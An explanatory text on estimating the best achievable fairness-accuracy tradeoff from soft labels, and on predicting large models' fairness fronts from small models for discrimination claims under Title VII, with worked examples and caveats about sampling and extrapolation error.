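A designer may want to know how far a trained model is from the best possible tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. In November 2026, Sharma, Koç and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this limit without using features or training fair models, in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. The method requires only each person's group and soft label, which is the probability that the correct answer is yes.

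A person with a soft label of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the expected number of mistakes if the decision is yes, and 0.9 if it is no. Without a fairness condition, the lowest error rate is therefore the average, over all people, of the smaller of these two numbers. With a condition on selection rates or true positive rates, the best rule uses a different cut-off for each group, and a single number, s, determines both cut-offs, as in FairBayes.

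Sharma and colleagues prove that the search for s needs to cover only a limited range, which for selection rates runs from 0 to the larger group's population share (if s can be positive). Suppose group A is 80% of the population and has the higher selection rate. At s = 0.8, A's cut-off is 1 and B's is below 0, so practically nobody in A is selected and everybody in B is. The gap has reversed, so some value of s between 0 and 0.8 must close it.

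The method estimates one point on the front as follows:

1. Split the soft labels into two parts.
2. Pick the middle of the range for s and use the first part to estimate the groups' cut-offs.
3. Use the second part to estimate the error rate and the gap at those cut-offs.
4. Keep the half of the range that contains the target gap, and repeat.

The designer can then repeat the search for other target gaps to trace the front.

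This bisection search does not remove sampling error. For selection rates, Sharma and colleagues prove that a group's average estimated cut-off differs from the correct one by at most

(s ÷ p) × √((1 − p) ÷ (pN)) + 2e^(−p²N/2)

where p is the group's population share and N is the number of soft labels in the first part. If s is 0.1 and N is 1,000, this is about 0.03 for a group that makes up 20% of the population. For a group that makes up 2%, it is above 1, so the guarantee is useless. Sharma and colleagues also prove that the estimated error rate and gap approach their true values as the sample grows.

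The cut-off guarantee assumes exact probabilities, which designers rarely have. On the Adult Income data, Sharma and colleagues used probabilities from a logistic regression, and their estimated limit was still better than the results of every fair classifier they compared. Either a correct limit or overconfident probabilities could produce this result. For people whose true probability is 70%, an estimate of 90% gives a minimum error rate of 10% instead of the correct 30%. The limit also applies to classifiers that use each person's group as an input, so a well-trained model without that information may fall short of it.

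### Extrapolating from small models

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, once an employer has shown a business need for a hiring model, someone who claims that the model discriminates has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. The claimant may be unable to train a competing model if the employer's is large, and the employer may protect its model and training data as trade secrets (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025, *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*).

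Cen and colleagues propose predicting the front for large models from small ones. They derive a formula for an upper bound on the front between cross-entropy loss and the difference in selection rates. The formula works as a scaling law, relating the front's position to model size and the amount of training data. A claimant can fit it by training as few as seven small models.

The procedure needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and of how much data the employer or developer used to train it. The claimant enters the two estimates into the fitted formula and compares the predicted front with the contested model's loss and gap. If the contested model is well above the predicted front, the claimant has evidence that a better model exists. The comparison is cautious because the formula is an upper bound, so the true front should be at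 least as good as the prediction.

But that caution depends on a good fit, and extrapolation magnifies errors. To illustrate with a straight line instead of the paper's formula, suppose models with 1 million and 10 million parameters have losses of 0.50 and 0.46 at the same gap. If every tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.04, a model with 1 billion parameters would have a loss of 0.38. If the two measured losses were each wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, the prediction would be wrong by 0.05.

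Cen and colleagues tested the scaling law in small simulations with synthetic data. The law still held when the simulations broke their proof's assumptions about how the data arise and about a kind of symmetry in the efficient models. This is encouraging about the form of the law, but the simulations did not include a model as large as one an employer might use to screen video interviews.

The law also requires that the employer could have found the alternative without undue hardship. Cen and colleagues suggest measuring how easy that would have been by the contested model's distance from the front. For this to be fair to the employer, the distance would have to be clearly larger than the extrapolation error.
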